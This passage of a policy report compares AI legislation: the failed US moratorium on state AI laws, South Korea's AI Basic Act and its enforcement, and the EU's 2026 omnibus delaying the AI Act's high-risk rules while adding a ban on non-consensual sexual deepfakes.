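Bullock and Arnold's reading fits the text best, because it explains why one clause had a date limit and the other did not. The drafters seem to have moved towards that reading because of the parliamentarian's second review. According to Obsolete, the revised text made clear that a state would risk its old grant only if it accepted new money.

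On that reading, Utah would have put $317 million at risk for less than $4 million if the department had divided the $500 million in the same proportions as the original grants. Cantwell warned that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might force states to accept the offer anyway by refusing to approve broadband plans that left out the new money.

Arnold and Bullock (2025) argued in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* that AI developers could have enforced the freeze themselves by asking a federal court to stop a state from applying its law, as airlines have done under similar wording in the Airline Deregulation Act. They thought this broke the Byrd rule because an outsider's lawsuit is hardly a term of a federal grant to a state. As far as they could tell, the parliamentarian had not ruled on the point.

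### Supporters and opponents

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta lobbied for the freeze, partly through the trade association INCOMPAS, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*. An anonymous technology lobbyist told Obsolete that the push really came from Andreessen Horowitz, and that the larger companies all wanted the freeze but were afraid of looking greedy. The US Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers and the National Retail Federation also backed it. Most of their members use AI rather than develop it, and they wanted to avoid fifty sets of rules.

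Supporters also cited competition with China. Cruz's committee titled its factsheet "Investing In AI and Beating China in the AI Race", and the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded group, reported spending at least $1 million on advertisements for the freeze. Lutnick promised that the bill would create "a single national standard for AI", but the bill did not contain one.

The complaint about a patchwork of state laws had some merit. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian group, pointed out that state legislation used 57 different definitions of AI. When Obsolete asked him for two laws that a company could not obey at the same time, he gave no example. Differing definitions still cost companies money, particularly small ones without lawyers, but Congress could have fixed this by writing a common definition.

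The opposition was much more varied. It included 40 state attorneys general from both parties, 17 Republican governors, some 260 state legislators, the Teamsters, the National Association of Evangelicals and the Heritage Foundation. Their reasons differed:

- Republican governors (2025) wrote that they supported the rest of the bill but wanted to keep their power to protect residents, and cited laws on sexual images and the use of people's likenesses.
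- Child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media feared for state laws on social media and chatbots.
- Performers and writers wanted to keep protection against AI copies. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, for instance, covers imitations of a singer's voice.
- Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri disliked giving large technology companies special treatment, and Greene objected to overriding the states.
- AI safety groups, among them Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Future of Life Institute, wanted states to be able to regulate frontier models while Congress did nothing.

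Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took a similar view to the safety groups, calling the freeze "far too blunt an instrument" in the *New York Times*. But Anthropic belonged to TechNet, a trade association that had suggested pausing state laws on frontier models until national standards existed, so its membership alone would have wrongly suggested that it supported the freeze.

### The Blackburn–Cruz compromise

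The most vocal Republican opponent in the Senate was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a state with a large music industry. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed on a new version that shortened the freeze to five years and listed laws that states could keep enforcing, including those on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's name, voice or image.

A law on the list qualified only if it dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, pointed out the same evening that the ELVIS Act falls almost entirely on AI companies, so it probably imposes a disproportionate burden by design. The exemption would then have failed to protect the laws Blackburn had negotiated it for. More than 130 organisations made a similar objection in a statement collected in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying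 About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. Common Sense Media complained that nobody had consulted it.

Blackburn withdrew her support the next day. She told Axios (2025) that the wording was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most" and that states should keep their laws until Congress had passed its own on children's safety and privacy. She then joined Cantwell, the Democrat Ed Markey and the Republican Susan Collins in backing an amendment to remove the freeze. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against the amendment.

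The 99–1 result exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz voted to remove his own provision once it was clearly going to lose. Counting the senators who had already committed themselves gives a better estimate. If all 47 Democrats voted to strip the freeze, they needed four Republicans. Blackburn, Hawley and Ron Johnson had publicly opposed it, Rand Paul had reportedly signed Blackburn's letter against it, and Collins co-sponsored the amendment, which makes five, one more than needed. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Scraps AI Moratorium* (2025), Cruz told the Senate that the compromise would have passed "easily" if Blackburn had kept to it. It might have passed, but with the other four still opposed, the vote would have been close.

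The freeze would also have had to survive the House. According to Inside Privacy, the final bill passed there by 218 to 214, so two more Republican defections would have defeated the bill. Greene had already promised to defect, though party leaders and the president would have pressed her hard not to. Sabatier's framework suggests that a secondary provision survives only if nobody whose vote the bill needs cares enough to fight it. Most Republicans wanted the tax cuts far more than the freeze, and a few members whose votes they needed hated the freeze.

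### Whether the broadband money created the opposition

Axios judged that tying the freeze to broadband funding "backfired", because opponents could now warn every state that it might lose its share of $42 billion, and because the link brought more scrutiny from the parliamentarian. The funding threat gave opponents a good argument, but it is less clear whether it won them many new allies.

Most of the opposition predated the link to broadband funding. The 40 attorneys general wrote to Congress in May, when the freeze was still a ban with no funding condition, and on the day the House passed it, IAPP reported bipartisan resistance in the Senate. Neither Blackburn's explanation for abandoning the compromise nor the governors' letter of June 27 mentions broadband, although the argument over the $42 billion was at its height when the governors wrote.

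The letter is weaker evidence than it seems, because a governor who is worried about a grant may prefer to talk about protecting children. One signatory, Greg Gianforte, governs Montana, where the BEAD grant equals 22 percent of the state budget, compared with 0.3 percent in New York. The money could have made rural Republicans more anxious even if they never mentioned it in writing.

The later attempt to put preemption into the defence bill came without the broadband grants, and it failed as well. Thirty-six attorneys general opposed it, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025), only four fewer than in May. This is only a partial test of the grants' effect, because opponents had already organised during the first fight.

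The broadband link probably intensified the opposition but added few opponents. It also forced Cruz to rewrite the provision several times in the last week, when he needed the time to win over colleagues. But he had no easier alternative, because without a link to the budget the freeze would have needed at least seven Democratic votes, and nobody has identified who would have cast them.

*Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the freeze failed because of how Cruz had to draft it for reconciliation, and that not all the senators who removed it objected to overriding the states. The claim about the senators is plainly true of Cruz and probably of most Republicans. But the paper overstates the role of the drafting, because the broad reach that so many opponents objected to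 was already in the House text.

### The safety laws at stake

Estimates of how many laws the freeze would have affected depend on which laws are counted. The Markup cites Stanford researchers who found 131 AI laws in 43 states since 2016, while the consumer group Public Citizen counted at least 200 laws on automation. California had 20, with 30 more proposals before its legislature. Most dealt with present harms such as faked images, discrimination in hiring, robocalls and algorithms that set rents. Under the freeze, states could still have passed such laws but could not have enforced them.

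The Senate text was harsher than the House's in one respect, because it dropped the exemption for criminal laws. The Center for American Progress warned that the Senate text could have blocked a new Utah law that treats AI-generated images as child sexual abuse material.

Hardly any of the laws then in force concerned catastrophic risk from frontier models. The two most important measures of that kind were not yet law. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June, and SB 53 gained its main safety duties a week after the Senate vote. Wiener might well have added those duties even if the freeze had passed, but developers would have had little reason to fear duties the state could not enforce before 2035.

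That applies to the House version. Under Cruz's final text, California and New York could have kept their frontier laws by refusing the new grant, and New York would have lost little by doing so. The states most tempted by the money were poorer and more rural and had passed fewer AI laws. Unless Cantwell was right about the $42 billion, the freeze had by then lost most of its power to block the rules that frontier developers most wanted to avoid.

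The attempt to block state AI laws may have helped them. A consultant to the freeze's opponents told Obsolete that the attempt made it awkward for national Democrats to attack state AI bills, as Nancy Pelosi had attacked SB 1047.

### The defence bill, the December order and the March framework

Supporters kept looking for another bill to carry the measure, and in November 2025 House leaders considered the annual defence bill, which is must-pass. Trump called for "one Federal Standard" in a post quoted in JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). Because the defence bill is not a reconciliation bill, the Byrd rule did not apply. Supporters no longer had to attach funding to the measure, but they needed sixty votes in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) reports that they never settled on a public text, which left opponents free to assume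 the worst. On December 2 the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

Nine days later Trump acted without Congress. His order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), creates a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and tells the Commerce Department to identify the ones it considers too burdensome. The order cannot cancel a state law, because only Congress or a court can do that. It also revives the threat to restrict broadband funding, but ISE Magazine's *New Executive Order Ties State AI Laws to BEAD Non-Deployment Funding* explains that the restriction covers only "non-deployment" money, what remains of a state's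 grant after it has paid to build networks.

The order also called for White House advisers to draft a law overriding state AI rules, with exceptions for child safety, data-centre infrastructure and state governments' own purchases and use of AI. In March 2026, the White House published its legislative framework, urging Congress to override state laws that unduly burden AI and to keep states from regulating how companies develop it. States would keep their powers over child protection, fraud and zoning. The White House also advised against creating a new federal AI regulator.

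These exceptions reflect the political lessons of the previous summer. Blackburn's list exempted laws protecting children and performers, and the order and framework again exempted child-safety laws. None of the three exempted laws on testing, incident reporting or safety plans for frontier models. Those laws survived in 2025 largely because AI safety groups were on the same side as parents, musicians and governors, who had far more influence over Republican votes. If a future bill satisfies those allies, the safety groups will have to defend the frontier laws with much less help. The 2026 House drafts took up preemption again, this time alongside federal rules.

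### Whether the fight delayed a federal safety law

The two campaigns took up about seven weeks in the summer of 2025 and several more in November and December. There is little evidence that they displaced a federal safety bill. A duty to test models could not have taken the freeze's place in the budget bill, because the same Byrd rule would have applied. No such duty was close to a vote elsewhere, and Cruz, whose committee would probably have handled it, was promoting a bill to let AI companies seek exemptions from federal rules. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, notes that the defence bill still carried some AI safety provisions after negotiators left preemption out.

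The burden on advocates is easier to see. Jason Van Beek, who lobbies for the Future of Life Institute, told Obsolete that he had not expected "having to fight this battle this early in the game". Small safety groups spent much of the year defending state laws, which, in Hall and Deardorff's terms, left them with less help to offer a legislator who might have wanted to write a federal law.

But the two defeats also gave companies that wanted to be rid of state laws a stronger motive to accept a federal safety rule. It was now clear that preemption would need Democratic votes in the Senate, and Democrats had little reason to provide them without federal protections in return.

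## South Korea's combined law on AI promotion and safety

On December 26, 2024, South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, which supports the AI industry and places binding duties on AI companies. The Act took effect on January 22, 2026. By contrast, the AI safety provisions in the US research and semiconductor laws of 2020 to 2022 bound almost nobody. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) describes South Korea as the first country to combine national strategy, industrial promotion and regulation of AI in one statute.

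### How a promotion bill acquired duties

A forerunner of the law, a bill to promote the AI industry, was introduced in November 2019 and lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in 2020. The National Human Rights Commission, a state body, advised members to include human rights protections in promotion laws of this kind, according to Asia Business Daily. Members of the next Assembly introduced the first version of the present law in July 2020 (OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026)), but they did not agree on a text before their term ended in May 2024.

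Members of the next Assembly introduced 19 AI bills within a few months. The law firm Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024) lists five from the ruling People Power Party, twelve from the opposition and two with sponsors on both sides. Such bills are hard to sort into promotional and regulatory ones because Korean drafters often combined the two aims. For example, a bill from the previous Assembly, reproduced in Digital Policy Alert's *Bill on Artificial Intelligence Liability*, would have made companies liable for harm from high-risk AI, but its stated purposes also included "fostering related industries".

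The two main parties' policy chiefs agreed on an AI law on November 13, 2024. Eight days later, a subcommittee of the Assembly's science committee merged the 19 bills. Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act and Mobile Phone Subsidy Law Abolition Bill* reports that the merged bill left out a category of prohibited AI because companies feared excessive regulation, but introduced responsibilities for companies that offer "high-impact" AI. The full committee approved the bill unanimously on November 26 (Yulchon's *The National Assembly Passed the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2024)).

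The Legislation and Judiciary Committee then reviewed the bill on December 17, and Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* describes three objections:

- Park Jun-tae of the ruling party complained that the merged bill let the science ministry investigate suspected violations, a power he said the original bills had not contained.
- Kim Yong-min of the opposition Democratic Party thought the exemption for defence and national security was too broad. He asked whether it could cover the tracking of lawmakers' locations during the president's attempt to impose martial law two weeks earlier.
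- An official from the culture ministry wanted AI developers to disclose lists of the creative works in their training data.

The science minister, Yoo Sang-im, told Kim that this was a basic law and that later bills could deal with defence. He said the prime minister had settled the culture ministry's request that morning. The committee approved the bill.

The Assembly passed the Act by 260 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions (Asia Business Daily's *Passage of AI Basic Act and Abolition of Dantong Act*), twelve days after impeaching the president. According to the international network APC, the parties passed it in the name of "cooperation for people's livelihood" and only civil society groups criticised it. The science committee had finished with the bill a week before martial law, so the political crisis did not get it moving. But the crisis probably reduced public scrutiny, and it gave both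 parties a reason to show that the Assembly could still pass laws.

### What the Act offers companies and what it requires

The bilingual text from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) now has 17 articles on developing AI technology and fostering the industry. Another ten cover ethics and trustworthiness, and six of those concern companies' duties.

| Subject | What the Act provides | Who has to act |
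|---|---|---|
| Data centres, industrial clusters and training data (articles 15, 23 and 25) | Government policies to build up and support them | The government |
| Small firms and start-ups (articles 17 and 18) | Special support | The government |
| AI Safety Institute (article 12) | A legal basis for its work | The government |
| Labelling (article 31) | Tell users in advance that a product relies on high-impact or generative AI, and mark what generative AI produces | Companies that offer such products |
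| Models above a computing threshold (article 32) | Identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and monitor and respond to accidents | Their developers |
| High-impact AI (articles 33 to 35) | Check in advance whether a system is high-impact, then manage its risks, explain its results, protect users and keep it under human oversight | Companies that offer such systems |
| Large foreign companies (article 36) | Appoint a representative in South Korea | The companies |

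The institute's legal basis is a more durable gain than it may look, because a Korean minister who wanted to abolish its role would have to ask the Assembly to repeal article 12. The US AI Safety Institute had no such protection.

A system is high-impact if it operates in a listed area and could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights. CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists ten areas, including energy, drinking water, medical devices, nuclear facilities, hiring, lending and school assessment, and the government can add others by decree. A company that sells software for scoring loan applicants would have to check whether the software is high-impact and could ask the ministry if unsure, but it would not need a licence.

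The Act's implementing decree sets the computing threshold at 10²⁶ operations used in training (Cooley, 2026), the same figure as in California's SB 53. The Korean duty is stricter on paper because it goes beyond disclosure and requires developers to assess and reduce risks. The threshold is high enough that it will probably apply to American and Chinese developers before Korean ones, which would have made it easier for Korean companies to accept. ITIF wants South Korea to remove the threshold.

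The penalties are very small. The ministry can investigate and order a company to correct a violation, but the maximum fine is 30 million won (Venture Square's *The Basic AI Act*), or about $20,000, a fiftieth of the maximum for one violation of SB 53. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, says one trillion won in yearly revenue is among the thresholds at which a foreign company may need a Korean representative. The maximum fine is 0.003 percent of that amount.

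### Pressure from both sides

The Act left so much to the decree, which the science ministry drafted, that there was a second chance to influence the rules in 2025. That March, 65 experts began work on proposed amendments, while companies complained that they could not develop AI to standards as vague as "high-impact" (Asia Business Daily's *Criticism of the "De Facto Regulation Law"*). A bill in the Assembly would have suspended some of the Act's duties. The Human Rights Commission urged the Speaker to treat the bill with caution (MLex's *South Korea rights commission supports regulatory provisions in AI law*, 2025).

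Some companies mainly tried to shift the burden to others. CCIA (2025), the US trade association that had also objected to SB 53, wanted the labelling duty to fall on businesses that build products with AI models rather than on the models' developers.

Civil society groups thought the Act demanded far too little. Before it passed, they had asked the Assembly for clauses on risk and responsibility. In a report published by APC (2025), the Korean Progressive Network Jinbonet criticises the Act for banning no uses of AI, defining high-impact AI too narrowly, setting weak penalties and exempting defence.

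In *‘영향받는 자’의 권리* (2026), an interview in a Korean journal on health equity, Chang Yeo-kyung of the Institute for Digital Rights considered the most serious gap to be the Act's exemption for hospitals and employers that only use AI. A hospital that uses a cancer-detection tool on patients has no duties under the Act, although the company that sells the tool does. She wanted the law to give rights to "affected persons", such as patients and job applicants. She also said the science ministry and industry had rushed the Act through without enough discussion with civil society. The Assembly's science committee did hold a public hearing in September 2024, but it had a finished text two months later.

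The ministry answered that it wanted the minimum necessary regulation. On December 21, 2025, the Human Rights Commission recommended substantial changes to the draft decree. Civil society groups supported the recommendations in a joint statement, *The government must accept the National Human Rights Commission of Korea’s recommendations*, which said the Act had to move beyond an "industry-biased approach". Three days after the commission's opinion, the ministry announced that it would keep the decree largely as drafted (Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). It also refused industry's request to suspend the duties.

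But industry did get a delay in enforcement. For at least a year from January 2026, the ministry will investigate or fine companies only in exceptional cases. According to ministry documents quoted by IAPP, the intended effect is "identical to a regulatory moratorium". IAPP's argument that the decree neutralised the Act by delaying its consequences and narrowing its reach is a little too strong, because the duties remain law during the grace period. The ministry could have recommended the bill to suspend them but did not. Still, the ministry could postpone penalties without a vote, whereas supporters of the US freeze on state AI laws needed Congress to pass it.

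### Enforcement by late 2026

By autumn 2026, the ministry was mostly giving advice. Its support desk had received 461 online queries by late September, including 212 about labelling and 117 about whether a system was high-impact (Cho (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'*). Companies may mark AI output visibly or with data that only a machine can read. Those that choose the invisible mark must also tell the user at least once in text or speech, and critics say this makes the invisible mark hardly worth using. A legal expert told Cho that model developers should do the marking because they have the technical means; CCIA had requested the opposite. A bill then in committee would divide the duty between developers and the businesses that use their models.

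The Federation of Korean Industries proposed 19 changes in October. It objected that the rules treated AI used only inside a company like AI sold to customers (Park, 2026, *사내용 AI까지 규제?*). This seems to be the opposite of Chang's complaint, and the boundary is unclear. *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*, a lawyer's column (Lee, 2026), explains that a company does not come under the Act merely because its staff summarise documents with AI, but the word "merely" leaves room for legal dispute.

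Edaily's *AI 사고, 과태료 3000만원이 문제가 아니다* (2026) reports a warning that high-impact AI could expose companies to large damages claims and class actions, which would cost them far more than a fine from the ministry.

### Whether the duties needed the industrial half

The case that safety duties advanced because they were attached to industrial promotion is stronger here than for the US laws. The project began as industrial promotion, legislators added the duties later, and nearly everyone voted for the combined law. The separate liability bill had failed in the previous Assembly. The science ministry, which wanted as little regulation as possible, would have had less reason to support a bill that contained only duties.

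However, the earlier combined bill had also failed in that Assembly, so combining the two aims was not enough to pass a law. By the end of 2024, other conditions had changed. The European Union had adopted its AI Act, a broad law that gave the Korean bill momentum and a model, and the Democratic Party, which held a majority in the Assembly, also wanted a law. The party could have passed some duties without the industrial articles, though there is little sign that it would have made them a priority. A stand-alone safety bill could therefore have passed, but its chances were fairly poor. A promotion law with fewer duties was the more likely alternative to the combined law.

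The clearest concession made to include safety measures in the law was removing the category of prohibited AI, which a contemporary report attributes to industry's objections. The evidence that the small fines were also a concession is weaker, because no earlier draft with larger fines has come to light. If Park's account is right, negotiators strengthened the bill in one respect by adding the power to investigate. In Sabatier's terms, industry could treat the remaining duties as secondary, because they banned nothing and the fines for breaking them were small.

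Since then, the law's industrial provisions have grown faster than its safety provisions. In December 2025 the Assembly merged nine amendment bills into one, mainly to bring AI into public services and improve access for vulnerable groups (Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Amendment Passes National Assembly*). Three articles in the current text are numbered as later insertions, and all three are in the chapter on industry. They cover help with the cost of AI products and the creation of research institutes.

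In November 2026, the National AI Strategy Committee, a presidential body, adopted principles for future AI laws. Members of the Assembly had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous four-year term, and the committee wants ministries to amend existing laws before proposing new ones (Kim 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선*). Defence is an exception, although the separate defence law that Yoo had suggested two years earlier was still only a plan. For companies, the committee prefers clarifying rules to adding duties.

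The committee also left room for separate laws on data centres and on misuse of AI. A data-centre law needs only to be important for competitiveness, whereas a law against misuse requires that the danger to people's lives or rights is already materialising and that existing laws cannot deal with it. These principles guide ministries and do not bind members of the Assembly, but a ministry that wanted a new safety law would have to meet the stricter test.

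## The European Union's delay of its AI Act in the name of competitiveness

South Korea's legislators had the European Union's AI Act as a model, but by the time the Korean law took effect in January 2026, the EU was preparing to postpone much of its own. In June 2026, EU legislators delayed the Act's rules for high-risk AI by 12 to 16 months, eased several other duties, and moved most rules for AI in machinery into a separate law. In the same package, they banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

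### What the 2024 Act requires

The AI Act bans a few practices and, among the systems it allows, places the heaviest duties on those it classifies as "high-risk". These include AI for listed uses, such as hiring, education, credit, biometrics and law enforcement. They also include AI that serves as a safety component in products that older EU safety laws already regulate, such as machinery, toys and medical devices.

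A company that sells a high-risk system must assess and reduce its risks, check the quality of the training data, document how the system works and let people oversee it. For many products, an outside body must check before the sale that the system meets the requirements. In other cases, the company may do this check itself. After the sale, the company must keep monitoring the system and report serious incidents. Fines for most breaches can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a large company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, far above the South Korean maximum.

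Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Their developers must document them and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and South Korea. The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce any serious risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents.

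### From the Draghi report to the AI omnibus

In September 2024, a month after the Act entered into force, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report on why Europe was falling behind the United States and China. He estimated that the EU needed an extra €750–800 billion of investment a year. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, summarises his argument that regulations accumulate, raise companies' costs and keep new firms out of markets. Draghi wanted the EU to simplify its laws, especially for small and medium-sized companies.

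The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, adopted this as its programme in February 2025. By June 2026 it had proposed ten "omnibus" packages to simplify existing laws on subjects from sustainability to chemicals, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. The AI Act was therefore one of many laws the Commission sought to simplify.

In July 2025 nearly fifty chief executives called for a two-year "clock-stop" on the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The signatories included managers from Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and the French AI developer Mistral (heise online, *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*). Poland had suggested a pause the month before, and the Czech Republic wanted at least two years, according to IAPP. The Commission declined to offer a general grace period. But it had said in June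 that it was open to a pause if the tools for complying were late (MLex, *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act*, 2025).

In October 2025, EU heads of government called for more simplification packages, including one on digital rules. The Commission published its proposal, known as the AI omnibus, on November 19. Under the proposal, the high-risk rules would have taken effect six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that technical standards or similar tools were ready, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028.

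The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, saying the amendments were "technical in nature", but it estimated that they could save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. According to Niestadt, about half of that would come from dropping companies' duty to ensure their staff understand AI, and between €68 million and €204 million from the delay. The total is less than a thousandth of the extra investment Draghi called for. The competitiveness case therefore depends on effects that are harder to measure, such as whether a manufacturer decides to launch a product in Europe.

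### The old and new dates

The elected Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must both approve an EU law. They settle their differences in closed talks with the Commission called trilogues. Negotiators reached a deal on the omnibus on May 7, 2026. Parliament approved it on June 16 and the Council on June 29. The omnibus entered into force on July 27, six days before the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

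The new dates below come from the adopted text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The law firm Cooley lists most of the original dates.

| Duty | Date in the 2024 Act | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, education and law enforcement | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| AI safety components in regulated products, such as toys and medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
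| AI safety components in machinery | August 2, 2027, under the AI Act | August 2, 2028, under the machinery law |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for newer systems | August 2, 2026 | No change |
| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | No change |
| Governments' duty to set up sandboxes, where companies test AI under supervision | August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2027 |
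| Ban on AI systems that make non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |

The delay will still affect some products after the new dates. If a company first sells a hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling it after the high-risk requirements take effect that December, without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. The 2024 Act already contained this exemption, but the delay extends it to products first sold in the additional sixteen months. Companies revise software often, so many of these systems will probably lose the exemption within a few years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

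### The dispute over machinery

IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center* reports that Parliament and the Council had already agreed on fixed deadlines when their talks broke down on April 28, 2026, over AI in regulated products. Parliament wanted to exempt all of these product sectors from direct regulation under the AI Act. The Commission would instead have added AI requirements to each sector's own safety law at some later date.

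Suppose an industrial saw uses a camera and an AI model to stop the blade when a hand comes near. Under the 2024 Act, it would have had to satisfy both the machinery law and the AI Act. In DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026), nearly fifty trade associations complained of a "double or even triple layer of regulation". They cited a Commission estimate that a small company could pay up to €319,000 at first and €150,000 a year after that for one high-risk system. Niestadt, citing the same original assessment, gives a maximum of €10,000. The two figures must measure different things. The Commission has since said some costs could be higher than it first estimated.

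Laura Caroli, a former fellow at CSIS, gives the case against the exemption in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (2026). Separate rules for each sector could contradict one another, overload the bodies that write technical standards, and leave products' legal status uncertain until the Commission had updated every law. The underlying disagreement is about whether ordinary product rules catch faults specific to AI. For example, a saw's hand detector might work in the factory's tests but fail on gloves of a colour missing from its training data.

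Most governments initially opposed the exemption. On April 19 the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, promised to free industrial AI from what he called a "regulatory straightjacket", Reuters reported from the Hannover trade fair. At the same fair, Siemens' chief executive, Roland Busch, said most of the company's €1 billion investment in industrial AI would go to the United States because of Europe's regulatory burden (The Star's *Siemens warns EU over restrictive rules* (2026)). On April 23 the other governments refused to weaken the rules, according to Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026).

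After the failed talks, Germany won the support of France and Italy, and the Council softened its position enough for a deal. By Caroli's count, machinery was the only one of the twelve product sectors to leave the AI Act's main regime. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) confirms that this was a late addition, because its title lists only the AI Act and a civil aviation law as laws to amend, while the adopted title also lists the machinery law.

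The adopted text requires the Commission to add AI requirements to the machinery law by August 2028, with protection "consistent with" that of the AI Act. If the Commission does this on time and in full, the saw's manufacturer will face much the same safety duties under a different law. If it is late, machinery will have a gap in protection that other products do not.

Manufacturers in the other eleven sectors got smaller concessions. Legislators made clear that AI which only improves a product's convenience or performance does not count as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone. By August 2027 the Commission must also identify cases where a sector's own law protects people equally well, so that some of the AI Act's duties can be lifted.

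### Who wanted what

The companies in this coalition wanted different things. Siemens and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, had called for the machinery exemption, according to a Reuters report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. SAP sells personnel software, so it probably had more to gain from the delay to the hiring rules. Mistral trains general-purpose models, and the clock-stop it had asked for in 2025 would have covered its duties, but the omnibus did not change them.

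They shared the argument about competitiveness. In the week of the deal, the heads of Airbus, ASML, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens published a joint appeal, Ericsson's *Europe's Tech Creators' Wake-Up Call*. They cited the Draghi report and their companies' 957,000 jobs, and asked for simpler digital rules, looser merger rules and public support for flagship projects, but did not mention the AI Act by name. The appeal followed a meeting with the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, according to The Star's *Top European tech CEOs call for easier AI rules* (2026). Its timing may have helped, but Caroli attributes the breakthrough to Merz's personal lobbying and industry's efforts to persuade other governments.

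Digital-rights groups, consumer organisations and trade unions opposed reopening the Act. The Social Democrats in Parliament called the wider package of digital changes unacceptable deregulation. The EU's data protection authorities accepted the general aim but objected to several details. Critics failed to stop the delay but saved some of the other safeguards the Commission had proposed to cut.

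| Safeguard | 2024 Act | Commission's proposal | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering systems that companies judge not to be high-risk despite a listed use | Required | Dropped | Required, in a simpler form |
| Staff understanding of AI | Companies must ensure it | Governments and the Commission promote it | Companies must take steps to support it |
| Using sensitive personal data to find bias | Only for high-risk systems, where strictly necessary | For all AI systems, under a looser test | For all AI systems, where strictly necessary |

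The registration rule is a useful check on claims about lobbying. *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026), by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, compares the Commission's proposals with companies' position papers. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association whose members include the largest US technology companies, had asked for the abolition of mandatory registration, and the Commission proposed to end it for this group of systems. This match cannot show that the companies caused the proposal, which legislators then rejected.

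Campaign groups' figures from the EU's transparency register have limits similar to those of US lobbying reports. Technology companies' yearly spending on EU lobbying rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025. Companies also reported 232 meetings with members of Parliament and 146 with the Commission in the first half of 2025 (Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*). These figures cover digital policy in general, and the meetings took place before the Commission proposed the omnibus. The groups also focus on American companies such as Meta and Google, whereas European manufacturers led the public push for the machinery exemption.

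### What stayed for general-purpose models

The omnibus did not postpone any duties on general-purpose models, including those meant to prevent catastrophic harm. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026, as planned.

Legislators even strengthened the Office, which now has sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot from the model's developer. The Office can inspect premises, order access to a system and impose fines. A company that defies an order can face further penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

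These rules probably escaped the delay for three reasons. They already applied, so delaying them would have meant suspending duties companies already had. The Commission also had a code of practice in place to help developers comply. And most of the manufacturers behind the campaign use general-purpose models but do not train them, so they had little reason to put political effort into Mistral's complaint. European industrial policy thus left the frontier safety rules largely untouched, while US companies were trying to remove similar state rules.

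### How the ban on sexual images got in

The Commission's proposal did not include a ban on AI systems that make sexual images. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, produced sexual deepfakes, millions of them by Caroli's account. The Council added a ban to its position on March 13, 2026, and Parliament's committees did the same five days later.

The ban covers realistic sexual images, video and audio of identifiable people who have not consented, as well as child sexual abuse material. A company may not sell a system intended to make such material, or a general image generator that lacks reasonable safeguards if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it. The rule on general image generators makes the ban a binding safety rule for ordinary AI products, because developers must test for misuse and correct reported failures. The ban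 also applies to organisations and professionals that use a system to make the material, but not to people who use AI for purely personal purposes.

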